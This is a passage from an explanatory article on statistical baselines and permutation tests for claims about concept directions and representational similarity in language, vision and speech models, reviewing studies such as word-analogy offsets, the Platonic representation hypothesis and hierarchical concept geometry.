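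A single effective dimension also hides differences between concepts. The standard deviation of the cosine between a fixed direction g and random embeddings is roughly the square root of g's share of the total variance. In the cloud with one dominant axis, the standard deviation is about 0.35 if g is that axis and 0.015 if it is any other. A cosine of 0.3 with a covariance-matched direction is unremarkable in the first case and about 20 standard deviations from zero in the second.

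Small samples make the effective dimension look lower than it is. If 500 embeddings come from a distribution with equal variance in all 4,096 dimensions, the formula applied to their sample covariance gives about 450. An estimate from a few hundred words may therefore depend more on the number of words than on the model.

A large common vector in all the embeddings can also distort comparisons between models. Picozzi (2026), in *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, compared the cosines between unembeddings across models. One model's pattern of cosines was the reverse of every other model's. Subtracting the mean over the vocabulary removed this reversal and raised the agreement between model families from 0.498 to 0.885. Offsets and differences of means do not have this problem, because the subtraction cancels the common vector, but uneven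 spread can still affect them.

### Reference values other than zero

Random vectors have a mean cosine of zero only if nothing in the analysis ties them together. Centring does. Suppose k vectors of equal length a sum to zero, and every pair has the same cosine c. The squared length of their sum is ka² from the vectors themselves plus k(k − 1)a²c from the pairs, and it must equal zero. Hence

c = −1/(k − 1).

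For three vectors this cosine is −1/2, an angle of 120 degrees. For four it is −1/3, or 109.5 degrees, and for ten it is −1/9, or 96 degrees. If the pairs have different cosines, their average is still −1/(k − 1), in any number of dimensions.

A random baseline has to go through every step that the real vectors went through. *Measuring Collective Semantic Change in Populations of Language Model Agents* gives an example with embedded posts from Moltbook, a social platform for AI agents. Each sample contained new, older and oldest posts. The study centred the mean embeddings of the three age groups by subtracting the sample mean from each. Across about 210 samples, the average angle between the resulting vectors was 120.0 degrees, compared with about 90 degrees for random vectors of the same lengths. The study attributes the 30-degree difference to the centring rather than to how posts diverge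 with age. Random vectors centred in threes would also have given 120 degrees.

Directions computed from some of the same words can also have a nonzero expected cosine when the embeddings are random. Two offsets that begin at the same word, such as "queen" minus "king" and "prince" minus "king", have an expected cosine of 1/2 because both contain the vector for "king" with the same sign. If the shared word ends one offset and begins the other, the expected cosine is −1/2. Overlapping groups have the same problem. For random embeddings, the mean of 200 nouns and the mean of the 50 plural ones among them have a cosine of about √(50/200), or 0.5. Shuffling the labels of the two groups separately would remove the shared words and give a null near zero, which is too low. Reassigning the embeddings among the words keeps the overlap and gives a null of about 0.5.

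Some attributes need several directions, which together span a subspace. Researchers often compare two subspaces using principal angles. The first is the smallest angle between any vector in one subspace and any vector in the other. The next is the smallest angle among vectors perpendicular to those already used, and so on. Because each angle is the smallest available, random subspaces appear slightly closer together than single random directions.

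Park, Pyun and Jo (2026), in *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, used random subspaces as a baseline for two models with about 4,000 dimensions, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. They trained one linear probe to predict the correct option and another to predict the option the model would choose. The mean principal angle between the two probes' subspaces was 60 to 80 degrees in the middle layers and nearly 90 in the later ones, compared with about 88.7 degrees between random subspaces of the same size.

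The angles in the middle layers are clearly smaller than the random baseline, but that baseline is easy to beat. On the three benchmarks in the comparison, the models chose the correct option on 33% to 59% of questions, so the two probes had the same training label on those questions. These shared labels alone would produce some alignment. A stricter baseline would replace the model's choices with random answers that are correct equally often.

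In the later layers, the angle reaches the random value, but the two signals are still related. Park, Pyun and Jo also projected the embeddings onto each subspace and compared the projections using centred kernel alignment (CKA), which scores from 0 to 1 how similarly two sets of vectors arrange the same items. CKA stayed between 0.4 and 0.8, while random subspaces scored at most about 0.2. The measures can disagree because the angles depend only on the probes' weights, whereas CKA also depends on the data. Positions along two perpendicular directions can be strongly correlated, as height and weight are when plotted on the two axes of a graph.

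### One overlap and two baselines

The choice of baseline made an especially large difference in Picozzi's comparison of language models. Picozzi compared the directions in which a small change to a model's final activation most changes its next-word probabilities. These directions were computed from the Fisher information, which measures how much a small step alters a probability distribution. Picozzi then translated each direction into a list of probability changes over a vocabulary the models share, so that models whose activations have different dimensions could be compared.

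The six leading directions form a table with a row for each word and a column for each direction. The length of a row is the total amount that word's probability moves, and the row's direction shows how this movement divides among the six columns. The overlap between two models measures how far their columns span the same subspace, with 1 meaning the subspaces are identical.

Between models of different families, the overlap was 0.698. It fell to 0.025 when Picozzi shuffled the words, so that a row in one model's table no longer corresponded to the same word in the other's. Shuffling breaks the match in both the lengths and the directions of the rows, so this drop is not enough to show that the models share most of their leading directions. Picozzi's second baseline kept the length of every word's row and randomised only its direction, and the overlap was still 0.636.

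The second baseline is so high because a few words account for most of the movement. In a given context, a language model gives most of its probability to a small set of likely words, and only those probabilities can move much. The likely words are largely the same across models, so the models' columns overlap on those rows whatever their directions. A common measure of overlap, the mean squared cosine of the principal angles, averages 6/N for two random six-dimensional subspaces in N dimensions. We would therefore expect an overlap of 0.636 if only nine or ten words moved, and 0.025 if 240 did.

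The real overlap exceeded the magnitude-matched baseline by 0.063 (95% confidence interval 0.056 to 0.070). Picozzi concludes that about 9% of the raw overlap reflects shared directions and the other 91% reflects shared probabilities. In a set of templated sentences, the excess was largest in the first five directions, at 0.080, and fell to 0.013 beyond the ninetieth. The excess was 0.088 for models of the same family and 0.064 across families. Sharing a tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, made no difference by itself.

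The baseline of 0.025 is enough to reject the geometric explanation, because unrelated tables of the same size would almost never overlap by 0.698. The magnitude-matched baseline tests the narrower claim that models share more than information about which words are likely. Row lengths are learned from text, so the 91% is a real similarity between the models, but it isn't evidence that they share directions.

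Picozzi reports a smaller gap of the same kind for relations such as gender, tense and country-capital. The mean cosine between the probability changes for different pairs was 0.49. A permuted control that preserved the marginal distributions gave 0.33, so the agreement is weaker than a comparison with zero would suggest.

### Running a permutation test

A permutation test turns a shuffled baseline into a probability. The steps are the same for most statistics.

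1. Choose the statistic, the items to shuffle and the number of shuffles B before looking at the result.
2. Compute the statistic on the real data.
3. Shuffle, then repeat the whole analysis, including the estimation of the direction and any choice of layer or setting.
4. Do this B times and compute p = (1 + number of null values at least as large as the real one) / (B + 1).
5. Correct p for the number of concepts and layers tested.
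6. Report the real value and the typical null value beside p.

Sikora, Lenartowicz and Plisiecki (2026), in *Supervised Semantic Differential for Cross-Cultural Concept Analysis*, followed this pattern to compare emotional meaning across languages. They used English, Polish and French words that people had rated for how pleasant and how exciting they are. The English and Polish words also had ratings for dominance, the sense of being in control. In word embeddings aligned across the languages, they estimated a direction for each rating in each language. Their statistic was the cosine between two languages' directions for the same rating. For each shuffle, they reassigned the ratings among the words within each language and estimated both directions again. The shuffles did not change the embeddings, so the null distribution included any unevenness that remained after they removed the component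 with the most variance. For every rating and pair of languages, p was below 0.001.

Shuffling labels without re-estimating the direction can make meaningless labels look highly significant. In the earlier example of 200 points with random labels in 2,048 dimensions, the two groups lie 6.4s apart along the direction fitted to them. Positions along that direction have a standard deviation of about 3.35s. If a researcher keeps the direction and shuffles only the labels used for scoring, the gap between two shuffled groups of 100 therefore has a standard deviation of about 0.47s, and the original gap appears to be more than 13 standard deviations from zero. If the researcher fits a new direction in every shuffle, each shuffle also gives a gap of about 6.4s, so the original gap correctly looks unremarkable.

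The extra 1 in the formula for p counts the real labelling, which is just another possible labelling if the labels mean nothing. It also keeps p above zero, so the smallest possible value with 999 shuffles is 0.001. If only a few distinct shuffles exist, running more does not lower the smallest possible p. In the study of Moltbook posts, three age labels could be assigned in only six ways, so p could not fall below 1/6. Sign flips have a similar limit. Five offsets have 32 patterns of signs, but reversing all five leaves their mutual cosines unchanged, so only 16 patterns are distinct and p cannot fall below about 0.06. Ten offsets have 512 distinct patterns, which is enough for p to be small.

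Sikora and colleagues also devised a test whose null hypothesis is that two languages share the same direction. They pooled the words of both languages, shuffled which language each word belonged to, and estimated a direction for each random group. Because both groups come from the same pool, the cosine between their directions is close to 1, and an observed cosine well below these null values indicates that the languages' directions differ. Two directions can pass both tests, which means they are more similar than chance but less similar than two samples from one population. The researchers caution that a low p-value in this second test may also arise because the languages' word lists contain different kinds of words.

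Testing 100 concepts in each of a model's 32 layers takes 3,200 tests. If no concept has a direction, about 160 tests will still give p below 0.05. The simplest fix, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests. This lowers it to 0.000016, which takes about 64,000 shuffles per test to reach. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest one that is no greater than 0.05 times its rank divided by 3,200, and accepts that result and all those before it. Under fairly mild conditions, at most 5% of the accepted results are then false on average.

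If the claim is only that some layer represents a concept, we can repeat the search over layers for each shuffle. We apply the same reassignment of labels to every layer and record the highest score in any of them. We then compare the best real layer's score with these maxima. This corrects for searching over many layers and accounts for neighbouring layers having similar scores.

Even a correctly adjusted p-value is a poor measure of effect size. Picozzi's excess overlap of 0.063 is more than 17 standard errors from zero, but it is only 9% of the raw overlap. In the comparison of languages, p was equally small for every rating, but the cosines varied. For English and Polish, the 95% interval for the cosine was 0.87 to 0.89 for pleasantness and 0.64 to 0.72 for dominance.

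### The Platonic representation hypothesis after calibration

Huh and colleagues (2024) proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, which claims that neural networks converge on a common representation of the world as they become more capable, even when some learn from images and others from text. Part of the evidence was that similarity scores between vision models and language models rise with model size. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) tested whether wider and deeper models would get higher scores even if their representations had no real relationship.

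Width matters because scores such as CKA are not zero for unrelated embeddings. CKA compares two models through the inner products between all pairs of items. Every item has a large inner product with itself in both models, which raises the score even if all the other inner products are random. For n items with independent embeddings and equal spread in d dimensions, the expected score is about d/(d + n). With 1,024 items and 8,192 dimensions, this is 0.89. Gröger and colleagues prove the corresponding result that the baseline grows in proportion to d/n when d/n is small.

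For uneven embeddings, the effective dimension replaces d in the formula. Picozzi found a null value of 0.316 for the middle layers of ten language models on 200 text fragments. The formula would give that value for an effective dimension of about 90.

A score based on nearest neighbours hardly has this problem. For each item, the score measures what share of the item's k nearest neighbours in one model are also among its k nearest in the other. For unrelated embeddings of n items, the expected share is k/(n − 1) in any dimension, or about 1% when k = 10 and n = 1,024.

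Deeper models can score higher by chance because researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two models with 128 layers each give 16,384 pairs. In simulations with unrelated random embeddings, Gröger and colleagues found that the highest CKA rose with the number of layers. Some of this inflation remained when they corrected each pair of layers separately and then took the maximum. It disappeared when they shuffled first and took the maximum within each shuffle.

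They then repeated the original comparison on 1,024 pairs of images and texts, using 204 pairs of models drawn from three families of language models and five of vision models. Each shuffle reassigned the texts to the images in the same way for every layer. They also rescaled the scores so that any score at or below the 95th percentile of the null distribution became 0, a perfect score stayed at 1, and scores in between were scaled linearly.

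After calibration, the convergence in CKA and other measures of overall geometry mostly disappeared. The correlation between linear CKA and the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45. For Procrustes distance, which measures how well a rotation can match one set of embeddings to another, the correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.39. For the nearest-neighbour score, it stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose that models converge on which items are neighbours. A version of CKA that responds mainly to short distances showed no alignment after calibration, so they found no such agreement on the distances between close neighbours. With video in place of images, neighbour agreement again rose with the language model's capability, but only for the larger video models.

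A correlation of 0.45 is still compatible with a weaker trend in overall geometry, and setting every score below the threshold to zero could hide small similarities. Gröger and colleagues therefore report little evidence for global convergence, which is a weaker claim than that there is none. Picozzi's results also show that the outcome depends on the measure and on what is compared. The models' rankings of the distances between contexts, based on next-word probabilities, had a correlation of 0.879. Calibration against shuffled contexts lowered this only to 0.869, but it reduced CKA on the middle layers to 74% of its original value.

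These p-values are valid only if the items are exchangeable, meaning that every reassignment would be equally likely if there were no relationship. Gröger and colleagues note that grouped data requires restricted shuffles that keep the groups together. For the 160 sentences about 16 professions in the previous section, this means shuffling labels by profession, so that all sentences about a profession get the same label. If eight professions have each label, there are 12,870 possible assignments, which is more than enough for a test.

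## Whether the differences for one concept point the same way

As the dimension grows, the cosines between random offsets cluster more tightly around zero, so parallel offsets become harder to attribute to chance, even though meaningless groups become easy to separate. Of the claims about concept directions, the claim that these offsets are parallel is the hardest to explain by geometry alone.

The usual statistic is the mean cosine over all pairs of offsets. With m random offsets in d dimensions, there are m(m − 1)/2 cosines, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√d. These cosines are uncorrelated, so their average has a standard deviation of 1/√(d·m(m − 1)/2). For 50 offsets in 300 dimensions this is 0.0016, so a mean cosine of 0.01 would be six standard deviations from zero. If the offsets spread more in some directions than in others, the distribution of the average widens but stays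 centred at zero, because a random offset is as likely to point one way as the opposite way.

Even very small mean cosines can be statistically significant, so the size of the mean cosine matters more than its p-value. When offsets have a common part and unrelated specific parts, as in the earlier gender example, the mean cosine is the share of an offset's squared length that lies along the common direction. If the mean cosine is 0.3, that share is 30%, and a typical offset is about 57 degrees from the common direction.

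### Averages that contain the offset being tested

Researchers often compare each offset with the average offset instead of with every other one. If the average includes the offset under test, the cosine is positive even for random vectors. Take m orthogonal offsets of length 1. Their average has length 1/√m, and its inner product with any one of them is 1/m, because only that offset's own contribution survives. The cosine is therefore

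(1/m) ÷ (1/√m) = 1/√m.

For 20 offsets that share no common direction, the cosine between one offset and the average of all 20 is 0.22. In 4,096 dimensions, that is 14 standard deviations above the mean for a random direction. If we leave the tested offset out of the average, the cosine is exactly zero.

*Analogies minus analogy test* (Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar, 2020) derives the general case. If N unit offsets have a mean pairwise cosine c, their mean cosine with their own average is √(1/N + (N − 1)c/N). If we instead compare each offset with the average of the other n = N − 1, a similar calculation gives a mean cosine of about c/√(1/n + (n − 1)c/n). The table compares the two for 50 offsets.

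| Mean cosine between offsets | Cosine with an average that includes the offset | Cosine with the average of the others |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.14 | 0 |
| 0.03 | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| 0.30 | 0.56 | 0.54 |

The bias is serious for weak concepts but almost harmless for strong ones. The table also shows that a cosine with an average is on a different scale from a cosine between single offsets. If the cosine between single offsets averages c, the cosine with their average approaches √c as the number of offsets grows. A study reporting 0.5 for the cosine with an average has therefore found about the same thing as a study reporting 0.25 for the cosine between single offsets.

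Randomly flipping the sign of each offset and recomputing the average also exposes the 1/√m bias, because the flipped offsets have it too.

### Offsets that share a word or a category

A left-out offset can still align with the remaining offsets just because they share a word. Two offsets that begin at the same word have an expected cosine of 1/2 even for random embeddings. If a researcher builds 50 pairs from ten starting words, each used five times, every offset shares its starting word with four of the other 49. This raises the mean cosine to 4/49 × 1/2, or 0.04, which in 300 dimensions is about 25 standard deviations from zero. Researchers can avoid this by using each word only once, or by holding out together all the offsets that contain the same word.

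Words of one category behave like partly shared words. Country names occupy one region of a word-embedding space and city names another, so an arrow from any country to any city points in roughly the same direction. Let p be the average cosine between two starting words, q the average cosine between two end words, and x the average cosine between a starting word and an end word that isn't its partner. If we pair the words at random, the expected cosine between two offsets is about

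(p + q − 2x) / (2 − 2x).

With p = q = 0.3 and x = 0.1, this is 0.22. A shared starting word is the extreme case, with p = 1 and q = x = 0.

The embeddings learned this clustering, so it counts against the geometric explanation. But it shows only that countries differ from cities on average. A direction for "capital of" should also lead from France to Paris rather than to Beijing, and the re-pairing baseline from the previous section tests whether it does.

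### Word analogies and shuffled pairs

Researchers first tested this in word embeddings with analogies. In 2013, Mikolov and colleagues computed "king" minus "man" plus "woman" and searched the vocabulary for the word whose vector had the highest cosine similarity to the result. They counted the analogy as correct if the search returned "queen". High scores on thousands of such questions became the standard evidence that the offsets are parallel.

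The search normally excludes the three words in the question. Linzen pointed out in 2016 that without this exclusion it usually returns one of them, most often "king". In the word2vec embeddings Fournier and colleagues examined, accuracy on grammatical inflections such as plurals fell from 68.6% to 9.9% when the search could return the question's own words.

A short calculation shows why. Let k and q be unit vectors for "king" and "queen", and let o be "woman" minus "man". The search prefers "queen" to "king" only if (k + o)·q is greater than (k + o)·k, which means that o·(q − k) must be greater than 1 − k·q. The squared length of q − k is 2(1 − k·q). If the two offsets are equally long, the condition becomes

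cosine between the offsets > 1/2.

Offsets for one relation rarely reach this value, so most analogies fail even where a common direction exists.

Excluding the question's words from the possible answers gives the test the opposite weakness, because it can then succeed even when the offsets point in different directions. Fournier and colleagues split the score of the correct answer into three terms: the similarity of "king" to "queen", the similarity of the offset "queen" minus "king" to the offset "woman" minus "man", and the similarity of "king" to the offset "woman" minus "man". The first term was the largest on average. The search can therefore find "Beijing" from "China" because the two words are close together, whichever way the France–Paris offset points. Levy and Goldberg had found in 2014 that choosing the answer by the offset's direction alone fails on many analogies that the standard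 test counts as correct.

Fournier and colleagues measured the offsets directly, using the Bigger Analogy Test Set, which has 40 relations with 50 word pairs each. For each relation they computed the mean cosine between offsets, which they call the offset concentration score. They then kept the starting words, shuffled the end words and recomputed the cosines, repeating this 50 times. Their pairing consistency score is the probability that two true offsets have a higher cosine than two shuffled ones, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The table gives their averages for word2vec, with mean cosines in the middle three columns.

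| Type of relation | True pairs | Shuffled pairs | Random starting words, real end words | Pairing consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection (singular and plural nouns) | 0.295 | 0.111 | 0.090 | 0.851 |
| Word formation ("teach" and "teacher") | 0.156 | 0.088 | 0.075 | 0.679 |
| Facts (countries and capitals) | 0.198 | 0.170 | 0.204 | 0.559 |
| Word meaning (synonyms, antonyms) | 0.031 | 0.015 | 0.069 | 0.539 |

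When both words in every pair were drawn at random from the vocabulary, the mean cosine was 0.000. High dimension alone therefore contributes nothing measurable, and even the weakest relations are above that baseline. Shuffled pairs give a much higher baseline. For facts, their mean cosine is 0.170, compared with 0.198 for the true pairs, and real end words paired with random starting words score slightly higher than the true pairs. Relative to shuffled pairs, word2vec represents word formation more consistently than facts, even though facts have the higher mean cosine.

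The average offset is the mean of the end words minus the mean of the starting words, so shuffling the partners doesn't change it. If all N offsets have length L and their average has length G, the mean cosine between offsets is (N·G²/L² − 1)/(N − 1), or roughly G²/L². True pairs can therefore have a higher mean cosine than shuffled pairs only if their offsets are shorter. By this formula, true inflectional offsets are about two-thirds as long as shuffled ones, while true offsets for facts are only about 7% shorter. The comparison is still valid, because if "Paris" is "France" plus a common direction, the two words must be alike in every other respect, and their offset will be shorter than the one from "France" to "Beijing".

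The choice of measure also changes which embeddings score best. Numberbatch, which combines word statistics with a database of common-sense knowledge, gets 36.0% on inflectional analogies, about half of word2vec's score. But its pairing consistency is the highest of the six embeddings tested, at 0.924 for inflection and 0.674 for facts. GPT-2's input embeddings score 0.651 and 0.513. Fournier and colleagues don't give p-values for individual relations, so readers can't easily tell whether a score as low as 0.513 differs from chance.

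The inflection results leave little doubt that a regular direction exists. *Paraphrases do not explain word analogies* (2021) accepts that word vectors have such regularities beyond the similarity of the paired words. It rejects one proposed explanation of analogy scores but does not settle how the regularities arise.

### One concept in different kinds of image

Unlike the word "cat", which pairs with "cats", a photograph of two fingers has no exact counterpart showing three. In *Do vision models know that three is three?*, Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh (2026) approximated such pairs for 46 vision models and ten concepts. They divided each concept's images into settings, which for the change from two to three were handwritten digits, raised fingers, dots and rendered spheres.

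Within a setting, they matched equal numbers of images of twos and threes one to one, minimizing the total distance between partners' embeddings, to pair images that were alike in other respects, such as handwriting style. They then held out each pair in turn and measured the cosine between its offset and the average offset of the other pairs. To test whether the direction carried over to another setting, they measured the cosine between the average offset from one setting and the offsets in the other.

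The baseline used random pairs of images from all the settings for that concept in place of the test pairs. A one-sided Welch's t-test, which compares two means without assuming equal variances, checked whether the cosines were higher for the real pairs than for the random ones. With m settings there are m² combinations of source and test setting, so the Bonferroni-corrected threshold was p < 0.05/m².

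Within a single setting, 99.1% of 2,530 tests were significant, compared with 52.2% of 13,984 tests across settings. That share was 99.3% for the change from dog to horse and 94.6% for young to old, but 46.9% for two to three and 18.3% for dry to wet. Sonthalia and colleagues call this pattern, in which a model has a consistent direction for a concept within each setting but not the same direction in all of them, fragmented linearity.

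The result within settings is easier to obtain than it sounds, because matched offsets beat the random baseline whenever the two classes have different means. Matched offsets all run from one class to the other. The two images in a random pair are interchangeable, so random offsets have no preferred direction and their mean cosine with any direction is close to zero.

Matching also introduces a small bias that the baseline lacks. If the class labels were meaningless, matching would shorten the individual offsets without changing their average, which would make the mean cosine positive by the formula for G and L above. With 30 images per class and squared lengths a fifth smaller after matching, the held-out cosine would be about 0.04. A baseline that shuffled the class labels and repeated the matching would have included this bias. The bias is too small to explain the results, because the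 cosines within settings range from 0.20 to 0.86 for the five models that Sonthalia and colleagues show in detail.

The test across settings avoids this bias because the direction and the test offsets come from different images. If we divide a cosine across settings by the corresponding cosine within the test setting, we get roughly the cosine between the two settings' directions. In a model trained on labelled photographs, the directions for "two to three" in dots and in fingers have a cosine of about 0.07. In SigLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, it is about 0.33, and for dots and spheres it is about 0.7. So even where every comparison is significant, the settings' directions are only partly aligned, and they are more closely aligned when the images are alike.

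The percentages also depend on sample size. The change from dog to horse had about 150 images per class and setting, while dry to wet had 30. The threshold for dry to wet may also have been stricter, because the attributes in that group had up to ten settings. Some comparisons that failed the test could have small positive cosines that a larger sample would detect.

For every concept, models with more consistent offsets within settings also had more consistent offsets across them, with rank correlations between 0.38 and 0.89. Part of this correlation is arithmetic, because the cosine across settings is roughly the cosine within the test setting multiplied by the cosine between the directions. It therefore rises with the cosine within the test setting even if the angle between the directions stays the same. But the difference between 0.07 and 0.33 for dots and fingers shows that this angle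 also varies between models.

Sonthalia and colleagues also used the direction from one setting to classify images in another, after centring with five images per class from the new setting. Accuracy tended to be higher in models with better agreement between settings.

Neuroscientists run a similar test on neural activity. *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex* (Bernardi, Benna and colleagues, 2020) describes abstraction as constructing variables from features that different instances share, which allows generalisation to new situations. *Neural representational geometries reflect behavioral differences in monkeys and recurrent neural networks* defines the corresponding measure, which involves training a linear decoder under some experimental conditions and testing it under others. Ordinary cross-validation holds out trials from every condition, so a decoder can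 pass it with a separate rule for each condition.

### Speaking styles and the size of an effect

In *ParaGeo*, Liu, Ou and colleagues (2026) applied a permutation test to speaking styles. They asked GLM-4-Voice, a language model that processes and produces speech, to say eight sentences in 80 ways, such as "hesitant tone" or "very high pitch". They kept the 590 responses that had usable audio and text output matching the sentence. They then played each recording back to the model with the same instruction and averaged its internal vectors over the audio. To capture how each delivery differed from the average delivery of the same sentence, they subtracted each sentence's mean vector. They then projected the results onto 16 dimensions.

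If a style has a consistent direction, its vectors should point the same way in different sentences. The mean cosine between vectors for the same style in two sentences was 0.285. Liu and colleagues compared this with 1,000 shuffles of the style labels. They shuffled the labels separately within each sentence, because using the same shuffle for every sentence would only have renamed the styles. The mean cosine under shuffling was 0.017, and 95% of the shuffles gave less than 0.031. They also classified each recording by its nearest style average, computed from the other seven sentences. This was correct for 9.5% of recordings, compared with 1.2% under shuffling. No shuffle matched either real value, so both p-values are 1/1,001, the lowest possible with 1,000 shuffles.

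The mean cosine is about 33 standard deviations above the null mean, but most of that distance comes from averaging over 1,915 pairs of recordings. In 16 dimensions, the cosine of two random vectors has a standard deviation of at least 0.25, so 0.285 would be unremarkable for a single pair. The classifier identified 56 of the 590 recordings correctly, compared with about seven expected by chance.

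The size of the cosine also depends on the projection. Before projection, the mean cosine was 0.152, with a 5th percentile of −0.16 and a 95th of 0.53. Projecting onto 16 dimensions nearly doubled the mean but lowered the accuracy from 11.7% to 9.5%. Liu and colleagues chose those dimensions using all eight sentences, including whichever one they tested the classifier on, which could make the results look better than they would on a new sentence. The permutation test is still valid, because they chose the dimensions without using the style labels and kept them the same for every shuffle.

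Some of the errors may come from the labels. The list includes "emphasis on 'must'", "stress on 'must'" and "heavy stress on 'must'" as separate styles, but none of the eight sentences contains the word "must", so no classifier could be expected to distinguish these three. No listeners checked that the recordings had the requested styles.

An earlier part of the study used only six styles in ten debt-negotiation scenarios and found more agreement. For each pair of styles, such as firm and hesitant, Liu and colleagues compared the difference between the two across scenarios. The mean cosine was 0.498, with pairs ranging from 0.137 for calm and neutral to 0.803 for firm and hesitant. All 15 differences were significant after the Benjamini–Hochberg correction.

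### Directions that are the same in two halves of the data

A direction estimated from many items can be almost perfectly reproducible even when the individual offsets are far from parallel. In a split-half test, a researcher splits the items in half, estimates the direction from each half, and measures the cosine between the two estimates. If the labels are meaningless, the expected cosine is zero.

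*From Stories to Features* (Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues, 2026) ran this test on 1,036 concepts chosen for their relevance to AI safety, such as honesty and deception. For each concept, two language models wrote 1,000 stories that expressed it and 1,000 that expressed its opposite, in matched pairs with the same opening situation. The concept vector was the difference between the means of the two sets. In the three language models tested, vectors from two halves of the stories had a median cosine of 0.994 to 0.995. The cosine was 0.39 to 0.47 with eight stories on each side, and 0.91 to 0.93 with 128.

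These figures fit a simple formula. An estimate from n items consists of the true difference plus noise whose squared length shrinks as 1/n. If k is the squared length of the noise for a single item divided by that of the true difference, the expected cosine between two independent estimates is about

r(n) = 1/(1 + k/n).

The values for eight stories imply a k between 9 and 12.5. With k in that range, the formula predicts 0.91 to 0.93 for 128 stories, which matches the observed values. Scherbakov and colleagues drew the stories on each side independently for those two sample sizes. When they split the full set, they kept matched stories together, which removes noise from the opening situation. The resulting cosines, about 0.989 for 250 pairs and 0.9945 for 500, both imply a k of about 2.8.

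Setting n = 1 gives an expected cosine of 1/3.8, or about 0.26, between the offsets of two single story pairs. So a split-half cosine of 0.995 is compatible with offsets that are typically 75 degrees apart. Any true difference between the groups, however small, will produce a split-half cosine near 1 if the sample is large enough. A high split-half cosine therefore shows that a direction is not noise, but it doesn't show that single offsets are close to parallel or that the direction represents the intended concept.

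Scherbakov and colleagues also checked whether the direction depends on the kind of story. They estimated one vector without the stories in a given language and another from only those stories, then did the same by genre and by the model that wrote the stories. The median cosine between the two vectors was about 0.95 for language, 0.92 for genre, and 0.87 for model. With samples of these sizes, noise alone would leave cosines of 0.98 or more, so the directions do differ. Part of each vector reflects how a particular model writes about honesty. The vectors still classified the omitted stories almost perfectly, with a median AUC of at least 0.993.

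In *Cross-Modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation*, Zeng, Subramani and colleagues (2026) estimated directions for eight concepts in three models that generate both text and images, using 100 pairs of short texts and 100 pairs of edited images per concept. Split-half cosines were at least 0.91, except in Emu3.5 and Liquid, where those for the image directions for emotion and for left and right ranged from 0.45 to 0.84. By the formula above, with 50 pairs in each half, 0.91 corresponds to a cosine of about 0.17 between single offsets, and 0.45 corresponds to less than 0.02.

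For text, even a high split-half cosine is weak evidence that a direction represents a concept in general. The text pairs were templated sentences such as "a person is happy" and "a person is sad", and Zeng and colleagues took the activation at the last word. Every offset for emotion therefore ran from "sad" to "happy", with only the subject changing. A direction specific to those two words would be just as reproducible as a direction for emotion in general.

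The agreement between text and image directions is better evidence, because the images share no words with the texts. In the middle layers of UniAR, the third model, the cosine between them was 0.60 for colour, 0.47 for emotion and 0.31 for age. Zeng and colleagues compared these values with the cosines between uniformly random directions, which have a standard deviation of 0.016. That baseline is too easy to beat, because UniAR's activations are strongly anisotropic. A stricter test would compare the text direction for emotion with the image directions for the other seven concepts. But anisotropy alone would not explain why some concepts align and others don't. For size and for left and right, the cosine between text and image directions was −0.02, even though each direction was reproducible within text or within images.

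## Orthogonal hierarchies and simplices: a claim tested against random concepts

Parallel offsets are unlikely to arise by chance in high dimensions, but right angles are almost unavoidable, so a claim that a model represents meaning through right angles needs especially careful controls. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2024) made such a claim about hierarchies like animal, mammal and dog. Critics then reproduced the paper's main plots with meaningless categories, and the researchers added new controls before presenting it at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2025.

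### Vectors for classes of words

The 2023 paper by Park, Choe and Veitch covered concepts that come in pairs of words, such as "king" and "queen". "Animal" has no such pairs, so Park and colleagues start from the set of all tokens that name animals. An ideal animal vector, added to the embedding of a text, should make every animal word more likely without favouring "dog" over "cat". Adding a vector changes the log-odds of "dog" against "cat" by the vector's inner product with the difference between their unembeddings. For this change to be zero, all animal tokens must have the same inner product with the animal vector. All other tokens must also share a single inner product with it, which a suitable choice of origin sets to zero. Park and colleagues then choose the vector's length so that the animal tokens project onto its tip.

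They call one class subordinate to another if its tokens are a subset of the other's. Adding the animal vector shouldn't change the odds of a mammal against another kind of animal, and the vector for that contrast is mammal minus animal. Park and colleagues prove that if exact vectors exist for all the classes, the following hold under the causal inner product from the earlier paper:

- animal is perpendicular to mammal minus animal;
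- animal is perpendicular to bird minus mammal;
- animal minus plant is perpendicular to bird minus mammal;
- mammal minus animal is perpendicular to dog minus mammal.

The mammal vector equals the animal vector plus a perpendicular part, so it is not perpendicular to the animal vector. The theorem would also hold for any nested sets of tokens with exact vectors, even if the sets made no sense as classes.

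Park and colleagues tested these predictions on Gemma-2B, a Google language model with a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens and 2,048 dimensions, and got largely similar results for LLaMA-3-8B. They whitened the unembeddings by subtracting the mean over the vocabulary and rescaling so that the variance is 1 in every direction. The classes came from WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy of meanings. Each class contained all the words below one entry, including plurals, verb tenses and capitalised forms. They kept only classes with at least 50 words in Gemma's vocabulary, which left 593 noun classes and 364 verb classes.

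To estimate the vector ℓ of a class, they used a variant of linear discriminant analysis:

u = C⁺m / |C⁺m|, and ℓ = (u·m)u.

Here m is the mean of the class's whitened tokens and C⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of their covariance matrix. Multiplying by C⁺ favours directions along which the members of the class hardly differ, as the theory requires. But 50 tokens have no variance in most of 2,048 dimensions, so the sample covariance is a poor estimate of the true covariance. Park and colleagues therefore used Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage, which blends the sample covariance with a multiple of the identity matrix. Giving the identity more weight brings ℓ closer to m. They also tried m itself, but the words of a class varied more along it.

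### The same plots for emotions and nonsense

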